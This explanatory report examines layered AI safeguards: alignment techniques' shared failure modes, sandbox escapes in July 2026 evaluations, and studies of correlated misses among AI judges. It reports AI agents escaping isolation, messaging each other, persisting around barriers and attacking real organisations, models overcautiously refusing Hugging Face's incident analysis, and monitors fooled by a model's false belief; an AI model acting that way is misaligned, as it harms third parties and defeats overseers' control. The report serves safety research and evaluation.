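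- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another model does some or all of the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- AI debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
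- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Developers then train those systems on the combined result and repeat the process.

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing to provide safety. They chose seven general failure modes after reviewing the literature, then argued for or against each of the 49 combinations of technique and failure mode. In the table, "yes" means they consider the technique prone to that failure.

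| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax: developers can't or won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
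| Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together against people | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
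| Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Dangerous generalisation: good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Number of "yes" ratings | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The ratings rest on short arguments. RLHF is vulnerable to capability jumps because people can't accurately rate work far beyond their own skill. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, because the feedback comes from people and no small group controls it. Nobody has shown that RLAIF works when the rating model is much weaker than the model it rates, so a sudden improvement between generations might make it fail. Scientist AI has no goals and so no reason to deceive, but it would probably perform worse than ordinary models, so companies would be tempted not to use it.

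RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they are prone to almost all the same failures. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share every weakness the table lists for RLHF, so adding them to RLHF removes none of those weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process, in which a model learns most of its abilities from huge amounts of text before developers shape its behaviour with examples and feedback. They conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky.

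They recommend combining techniques that fail in different conditions, such as debate and representation engineering, which share only one failure condition in the table, dangerous generalisation. They also argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of existing ones. For example, a second technique that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, adds more protection than one that fails 10% of the time but only when the first does too.

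It isn't clear that the combinations would work in practice. Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate. Debate also assumes a model learns its abilities and good behaviour together, but companies now teach most of the abilities first.

The ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" could mean a 2% chance of failure or a 90% chance. Two techniques that are both prone to early deception might still fail on different occasions, so the table can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate.

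The table also disagrees with the text in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens Dung and Mai's case for it as one of the two most promising. The text also lists capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table is unclear on this. Representation engineering is prone only to early deception according to the text, but the table adds dangerous generalisation. The table and text agree on the three cheap techniques, so these discrepancies don't affect the finding about them.

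The larger limitation is that Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they call promising additions because they work so differently. Almost everything in their table therefore concerns one layer of a deployed system, the model's trained behaviour. The analysis is a good reason to doubt that several kinds of training amount to several layers, but it doesn't show that filters or human reviewers fail when training does. Filters and LLM judges could also generalise badly, though, because they are trained models too.

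### What two companies assumed about isolation

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests of hacking ability and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had run the tests without the safeguards they put on public products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that such tests omit these safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, and that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Isolation therefore had to provide most of the protection that several layers provide in a public product.

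OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The company had "tested and validated" the sandbox involved. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Previously unknown flaws in the service let the agents get out and leave messages for one another. The barrier around the agents and the barriers between them depended on the same software.

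OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That estimate may be generous, because the investigators used what they had learned from the incident to improve their monitoring techniques. One team had also noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July didn't know how significant these signs were.

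Anthropic made a simpler assumption, that its tests had no internet access, and nobody had properly checked it. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic discovered this only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents, and a later search found a fourth from January. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

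The false statement about internet access may also have weakened the model's own restraint, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real computers as part of an exercise. Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation in its July account, but said in a later assessment that it had given too much weight to what the models said they believed. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It was much less likely to attack when there were clues that it did not have permission.

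A separate incident also suggests that the open connection wasn't the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in an AISI test where the testers had deliberately provided internet access.

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had first reported. A new type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The same false belief could therefore have made both the model's restraint and the monitor fail. The auto mode classifier, which never sees the agent's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three incidents. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

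Anthropic and its competitor Meta both relied on the same outside firm, Irregular, for isolation. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

Having more than one vendor helped Hugging Face respond to the intrusion. It first tried Claude models, but their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one, and the models refused. The company then switched to a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

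### Intelligent adversaries

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often two pumps fail together because causes such as floods and rust aren't deliberate. Critics of importing these methods into AI safety object that correlations measured on ordinary cases are weak evidence of how layers fail under deliberate attack, since an attacker can look for a weakness the layers share and make layers that normally fail separately fail together.

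The joint miss rate of two layers is the average, over ordinary cases, of θA × θB, the chance that a case defeats both. An attacker who can choose the case will look for one where that chance is as high as possible, and it can be high for some cases even when the average is low.

The two layers that tended to miss different cases jointly missed 0.0011 of all cases. Suppose one case in 10,000 is of a rare kind that each layer independently misses half the time. These cases would add only about 0.000025 to the joint miss rate, which few tests would detect. But an attacker who discovered them and sent nothing else would get past both layers a quarter of the time, more than 200 times the measured rate.

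One reply is that much of the harm doesn't come from attackers. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an attacker, and goals of its own. The company tuned the classifier mainly for overeagerness and mistakes, and ordinary cases are the right test for those. But the boundary between these failures and attacks isn't sharp. OpenAI's agents, which were trying to pass a test, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible and kept looking for ways around the barriers, much as an attacker would.

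Researchers can also measure overlap under attack. An earlier study described in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested seven layers against an adversary that adapted its attacks, and found that the layers' misses were still correlated. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that attacks which reliably fooled monitors into approving fraudulent payments worked only on monitors that relied on the same source of evidence. Giving monitors different evidence therefore still helped, though it didn't stop every attack.

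Auto mode uses a similar idea. One check scans the material an agent reads for planted instructions. The other, a classifier, sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so the planted text can't influence it. An attacker has to get the text past the scan and then make the agent choose an action that the classifier will accept as authorised. Anthropic says this is significantly harder than defeating either check alone, but gives no figure for the combination.

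Attacks also cost time and may expose the attacker. In the example with a 25% chance of success, suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting the attacker's account banned. The chance of success before a ban is then

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%

A persistent attacker would eventually succeed if there were no bans. A ban often forces the attacker to start again with a new account, so protection depends on how easy it is to open one.

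Cybersecurity has always faced intelligent opponents, and it still uses layers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that defence in depth is central to nuclear safety but is one of several concepts in cybersecurity. Treating it as one of several concepts seems sensible for AI too. If the layers' failures are highly correlated on ordinary cases, that is a bad sign with or without an attacker, because it means the shared weakness is easy to find. A low correlation is reassuring about accidents but is only weak evidence that the layers will stop an attack.

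### Several weak layers or one strong one

A wider criticism is that defence in depth can encourage people to build many mediocre protections when they should build one good one. A thief with bolt cutters can get through each extra weak lock on a bicycle in a few seconds, so one lock the cutters can't break protects the bicycle better than five they can. A sufficiently capable attacker, or a future AI system far more capable than its monitors, might get through any number of weak layers in the same way.

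The choice matters because money and skilled people are limited. Suppose a company can afford either one layer that misses 1% of harmful cases or three that each miss 20%. If the three fail independently, they jointly miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, which is slightly better than the single layer. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause common to all three, the beta-factor model gives

0.1 × 0.2 + (0.9 × 0.2)³ ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

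The single layer is now more than twice as good as the weak layers combined. In this example, it is better once shared causes account for a little over 1% of each weak layer's misses.

Perrow's warning about complexity and Sagan's about overconfidence also apply to adding layers to an AI deployment. One clear argument that a system is safe may be easier to check than ten partial ones, which matters especially if a single failure would be catastrophic.

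It is hard to find a layer strong enough to rely on, and hard to know that it is strong enough. Dung and Mai prefer defence in depth because no known technique guarantees enough safety by itself. The International AI Safety Report says that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. OpenAI's tests had given it good reason to think its sandbox was strong, but the sandbox failed. Even an imperfect monitor might then have given the company time to stop the agents.

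A developer can have both a strong main barrier and a backup that takes fewer resources, especially if the backup already exists. OpenAI has since begun building more isolated sandboxes, along with network controls meant to ensure that compromising one service isn't enough to reach the internet. It also now requires its reasoning monitors to run whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests.

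## How often do AI safeguards miss the same cases?

Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire ran several safeguards for AI agents on the same dangerous actions to measure how often the safeguards fail together (*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, October 2026). Two AI judges shared many of their misses, while an AI judge and a set of fixed rules shared few.

### Five layers and 560 dangerous actions

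Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 labelled "block" included commands that would steal data, expose passwords or destroy files.

Five layers judged every action: a rule layer with 174 text patterns and four LLM judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The LLM judges saw each action but not its written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained words that gave away the threat.

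Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. They missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about 6 expected if the two judges had failed independently. The rule layer missed 75, more than either judge, but Opus missed only 7 of the same actions.

| Pair | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate under the product rule | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
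| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. Haiku missed 49% of those, compared with 10.5% of all dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 12% of the 59, about the same as its usual rate.

All six pairs of judges had a statistically significant correlation, but none of the four pairs of a judge and the rule layer did. That fits Littlewood and Miller's theory, since matching text patterns is a very different method from asking a language model. But Yang doesn't claim that the rule layer is independent of the judges. Yang had set a limit beforehand on how strong a correlation could be and still count as independence, and the data couldn't show that any pair was within it. There were so few joint misses that a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed.

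### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang's measure of overlap asks how many independent layers would let through the same share of cases as the real ones. If k independent layers each have a miss rate of g, they jointly miss gᵏ. Setting gᵏ equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for k gives

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

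The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus it is simply 0.105, so the result is

ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.105 = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 ≈ 1.3

For the rule layer and Opus, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and the result is

ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 = −4.38 ÷ −2.13 ≈ 2.1

The second judge was worth about a third of an extra layer, while the rule layer was worth a whole one. Reproducing the overlap between Haiku and Opus in the beta-factor model requires a β of about 0.46, whereas the industrial checklist in IEC 61508 gives 0.1 at most.

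The lowest possible result, which Yang calls the floor, depends on how the two layers' accuracy compares. Two layers overlap completely when the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. Their joint miss rate then equals the stronger layer's own miss rate. If both are equally accurate, as Haiku and Opus were, the floor is exactly 1. For the rule layer and Opus, it is 1.06.

The floor rises quickly when one layer is much worse than the other. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Paired with Opus, it has a floor of

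ln 0.105 ÷ ln √(0.857 × 0.105) ≈ 1.87

The blocklist could therefore score 1.87 without catching a single action that Opus missed. A result close to 2 means little for such a pair, so Yang reports the floor next to every result.

Each pair of judges counted as between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while each pairing of a judge with the rule layer counted as between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together counted as fewer than two layers.

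### Why accuracy was a poor guide

Companies usually report how accurate a safeguard is by itself. Yang tested whether that figure predicts how much a safeguard adds to other layers. For each possible set of three of the four judges, Yang added another layer and counted the dangerous actions that only the new layer blocked. The table adds up the counts for the four sets, so it can include the same action more than once.

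| Added layer | Miss rate by itself | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Crude blocklist | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge were about equally accurate, but the rule layer added four times as much protection. The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added no protection overall, because every set of three judges already blocked the actions that the new rules caught. The new rules strengthened a part of the system that was already strong, like the proposal to reinforce the I-35W bridge's truss members but not its gusset plates.

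The new rules even made the rule layer look less independent of the judges on cloud-related actions. The rule layer missed fewer actions than before, but the number that both it and each judge missed stayed the same, so each judge also missed a larger fraction of the actions the rule layer still missed.

The four examples show that a company could spend money making a layer more accurate and get no extra protection, though Yang acknowledges that four are too few to establish a general law. The company would find this out only by testing all the layers together.

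### When a layer asks for a human

The layers could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and no other layer did it for more than 17. GPT-5.5 was easily the best judge if "review" counts as a catch, missing 1.4% of the dangerous actions, but its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8% if "review" counts as a miss.

Five of Yang's conclusions changed with this scoring choice. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that had got past all three Claude judges, but it blocked only 13 and sent the other 8 for review. The table of added layers uses the stricter scoring, which counts only outright blocks. Under the lenient scoring, the rule layer's lead over the remaining judge shrinks to 31 against 21.

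The right choice depends on the reviewers, and Yang had no data on them. If they stopped only 13.6% of the actions sent to them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 8.7%, close to the stricter figure. Reviewers who see only suspicious actions would probably do better, at least until they had too many to read.

### Cases the rules weren't written for

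The rule layer and all three collections of actions in the main test come from Yang's own project. The project team had tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after finding gaps with another. On those two, the rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions. On the third, which covers cloud services, databases and other areas that the standard rules don't target, it missed 52.9%.

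An independent layer can therefore still add little protection. If it misses 53% of cases, it lets through about half of what its partner misses. The third collection also has only 87 dangerous actions, too few to confirm on their own that rules overlap with judges less than judges overlap with one another.

Yang then tried 558 risky command-line snippets that another team had collected. Every layer failed to block most of them. The rule layer missed 431 and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. To compare pairs with different floors, Yang used a scale on which 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence:

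| Pairs | Main test | Another team's snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| Two judges | 0.08 to 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

On outside material, the rule layer still overlapped with the judges less than the judges overlapped with one another, but it was no longer close to independent, so the near-perfect agreement with the product rule did not hold. This is probably the most important qualification to Yang's result. Nobody in these tests adapted attacks to the layers either, so the figures don't cover deliberate attacks.

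### Models that give the same wrong answers

Two large studies from 2025 had already found that models make overlapping errors in ordinary question answering. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

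| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and design. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer would have gained very little variety by buying both. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

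Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their measure also can't be converted into a joint miss rate. When the only choices are to block or allow, two layers that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that does cover such decisions. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and just as accurate:

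similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Yang's data can serve as an example. Haiku and Opus both caught 471 of the dangerous actions and both missed 29, so they agreed on 500 of the 560, or 89.3%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have agreed on 81.1%. The similarity is

(0.893 − 0.811) ÷ (1 − 0.811) ≈ 0.43

A score of 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. The full version, CAPA, also accounts for how likely each model was to choose each answer.

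### What this means for AI that checks AI

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, since a good model deserves high marks and also tends to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.

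Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors alone can cause this. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges in their data therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An AI reviewer is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself, which are the ones where a second opinion is most useful.

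Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. If that trend continues, layers could improve individually while protecting less together. For example, two independent layers that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 1% of cases, while two that each miss 5% but share half of their misses would both miss 2.5%.

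Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from deciding whether an agent's command is safe. Goel and colleagues also note that they found correlations and didn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. To show causation, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

### Newer judges and mixed panels

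Later work has confirmed this overlap among stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of judges:

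effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

The three leading models are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges, made by giving five smaller models two styles of prompt. Their average correlation was 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so any number of judges like these would be equivalent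 to at most about 2.6 independent ones.

This effective number describes how much information an average of the votes contains, whereas Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers describe how often all the layers miss the same case. Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the nine-judge majority on one dataset and better on two others. In a majority vote, weaker judges can outvote the best one. But in a stack where any layer can block an action, adding a judge can't increase the joint miss rate, though it can increase false alarms.

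Using judges from different companies seems to help little. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and each pair that included it amounted to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, much like the other pairs. The benefit is somewhat larger for AI-written code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote of three AI-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, mixing models lowered the correlation, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent.

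Mixing strong and weak judges is more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were much less accurate. On the main dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

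Some pairs of models also share far fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two models' answers share many patterns if they compress together into little more space than one model's answers alone. The researchers corrected for how often each character appeared, so that only patterns in the order of the characters counted. On ten other tests, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as many shared errors above the number expected by chance as the pairs that differed least. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way improves a set of safeguards.

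Even different kinds of AI judge can make the same mistakes. Yang tested only general-purpose chat models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared such models with specialised ones that grade work against a list of criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the chat models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models.

### Hard cases or shared blind spots

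Even judges with nothing in common can be expected to miss some of the same cases because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, some cases are harder than others. Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' excess joint misses these differences in difficulty explained. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty as the share of the other layers that missed it.

The share of the excess that difficulty explained depended on which other layers Yang used to score difficulty. With only the two remaining judges, the share was 53.9% under the lenient scoring and 61.8% under the strict scoring. When Yang added the rule layer, the shares fell to 31.8% and 48.1%. Yang concludes that the share can't be determined from the data.

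Other researchers' ways of measuring difficulty also lead to very different answers. Kohli measured it by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. This measure explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of small models. Controlling for it left the correlation between leading judges almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

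These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. But difficulty seems to explain the most when it is measured using models like the judges. That makes sense if the judges share blind spots, because an action that fools every chatbot will be rated as hard when chatbots are used to measure difficulty, even if a simple rule would catch it. In Yang's test, the three sets of judges that included GPT-5.5 each failed to block between 19 and 25 dangerous actions, and the rule layer blocked between 17 and 22 of those. Most of them can't have been hard for every kind of layer, although the project team had patched the rules using some of the same material.

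Difficulty may matter more in other systems. The earlier study of seven layers against jailbreaks found a positive correlation in every pair of layers it could measure. A revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), found that none of these correlations was clearly stronger than the one between two test runs with no safeguards. The layers may therefore have failed together largely because the model itself is more likely to answer some harmful requests than others.

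Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the apparent shared errors, since judges that all answered correctly would all be marked wrong, but they don't seem to be the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied models' estimates of unknown quantities and found that 5.5% of the reference answers might be wrong. Removing those answers changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

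The same joint miss rate can result from hard cases or from a blind spot that the judges share, but the two causes need different remedies. If the text of an action doesn't show why it is dangerous, the layers need more information about what the agent is doing. If the judges share a blind spot, adding a layer that is built differently may be enough.

### A judge that changed without notice

Yang had asked for Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. Yang had recorded which model answered each call, expecting version changes to be rare. In 36 of the 50 batches, that record was the only sign that a different model had answered.

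The older model replaced the newer one unevenly across the three collections. It judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection that the rules weren't written for, but 50% and 32% of those in the other two. Yang had planned to exclude any batch that came from the less common version. That would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported results for each version separately.

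The main finding held, and the rule layer showed little correlation with either version of Opus. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude judges. Under the strict scoring, pairs of judges amounted to between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, while pairs that included the rule layer amounted to between 1.9 and 2.2.

The accuracy of individual judges was much less stable. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions in the main test, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat. But Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. The two tests differed slightly in other ways, but Yang attributes most of the difference in misses to the model version. A company that tested its safeguards with one of these models and unknowingly ran the other could have more than four times as many misses as it expected, or 19 times as many false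 alarms.

Yang doesn't infer a cause for the switch to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's safeguards may be responsible. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that classifiers can decline a request to Opus 5 and that developers can arrange for another Claude model to answer it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, exchanges that look like cybersecurity risks fall back to Opus 4.8, and anything the model reads can trigger the fallback. A list of dangerous commands could easily trigger it. This would fit the uneven pattern, but only 12 of the 50 batches followed a recorded refusal.

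If that explanation is right, one safeguard had been changing another, and the person relying on them didn't control when. Suppose a company uses Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as two judges. Whenever a classifier diverts a request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 judges the same action twice. The company would lose its second opinion mainly on the actions that looked most like attacks.

The change is hard to see from outside. *API-TAIL* (2026), which studies providers that secretly substitute cheaper models, points out that no single response reveals a partial substitution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that outsiders rarely check whether the model behind a fixed name has changed. Yang's GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that did not record which version had answered, so the model could have changed there too without leaving any trace.

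## How can shared dependencies and shrinking margins be found before a failure?

Yang noticed the switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 only because the test recorded which model had answered each call. Changes like this usually go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Engineers in older industries have several methods for finding them, and most have a counterpart for AI systems.

### Recalculating before each change

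In January 2008, less than six months after the I-35W bridge collapsed, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2008) addressed similar steel truss bridges, which could fall if one critical part failed. It recommended that owners calculate the strength of "all structural elements, including gusset plates" before making any change that may significantly increase the stresses. Engineers had usually recalculated only the part they believed was weakest.

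The check took more than five years to become binding. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) issued an advisory on the same day as the recommendation, but the advisory, *Load-carrying Capacity Considerations of Gusset Plates in Non-load-path-redundant Steel Truss Bridges* (2008), only "strongly encouraged" owners to check the plates. Two days later New Jersey's transport department, NJDOT (2008), told bridge owners to add the plates to their procedures. The FHWA asked the NTSB in 2008 and 2009 to mark the recommendation as done, according to letters in *FHWA Research and Technology Evaluation* (Edmiston, Merrefield and colleagues, 2016). The NTSB refused until the check was part of the national bridge manuals, which have the force of a federal rule. State bridge officials voted to add it to the manuals in July 2013.

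Minnesota moved faster, and by the summer of 2008 it had recalculated the strength of all 25 steel truss bridges on the state system, including unmodified ones. According to *Mn/DOT's Response to National Transportation Safety Board Recommendations* (2008), none had a design error like the one at I-35W. But the review did find lost margin, as on the Blatnik bridge, and it changed what inspectors looked for.

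After the I-35W bridge collapsed, state reviews made people take seriously problems on two other bridges that ordinary inspections had missed or played down. The DeSoto Bridge in St. Cloud came from the same design firm as I-35W and looked nearly identical. Inspectors examined it two days after the collapse and found no deficiencies, according to MPR News' *Officials weigh next steps for the DeSoto Bridge* (2008). They noticed bent gusset plates only after the state had reviewed the design in January 2008, and the state closed the bridge that March. On the Winona bridge, inspectors had recorded rusted gusset plates before the I-35W collapse, but engineers didn't regard such plates as a problem, so nobody was alarmed. Star Tribune's *MnDOT found rusted gussets on the Winona bridge before 35W collapse* describes how the state shut that bridge too when its turn for review came.

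Recalculation also takes time and can lead to an expensive replacement when repair is possible. Minnesota brought forward a $30 million replacement for the DeSoto Bridge, according to ENR's *Minnesota DOT Shuts Bridge, Citing Bent Gusset Plates*, but MPR News' *St. Cloud bridge could have been repaired* (2008) later reported that repair had been possible. A study for the Washington State Department of Transportation called the federal procedure for checking plates somewhat difficult and time-consuming.

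At first, engineers disagreed about how to calculate the strength of gusset plates. The FHWA published a guide in 2009, and some plates rated so poorly under it that states strengthened them or restricted traffic. Many of those bridges had no history of trouble, so engineers suspected that the guide was too cautious. A clean record is weak evidence of strength, but later tests suggested the engineers were partly right. FHWA's *Guidelines for Design and Rating of Gusset-Plate Connections for Steel Truss Bridges* reports that researchers broke 12 full-scale connections and modelled 201 more on computers. For one type of failure, the 2009 guide had limited engineers to as little as 74% of a plate's calculated strength. On average, the plates failed at 102% of that strength. The researchers recommended using 88%, to allow for variation between plates.

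For an AI deployment, the equivalent is to retest all the layers together whenever a model, a tool or the level of traffic changes. Retesting only the part that changed would repeat the old practice on bridges. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that safeguards must always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. The company also needs to keep a running total of its changes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code review can miss the combined effect of many small changes to security policy because it judges each change separately. The deck and the barriers added weight to the I-35W bridge in the same piecemeal way.

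A test at today's load doesn't show how much margin is left. Google's first measure for preventing overload is to test servers to their limit, because it is very hard to predict which resource will run out. A company could test its human reviewers similarly by mixing known dangerous cases into their queue, gradually increasing the volume, and recording when they start to miss more of those cases.

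### Searching for common causes

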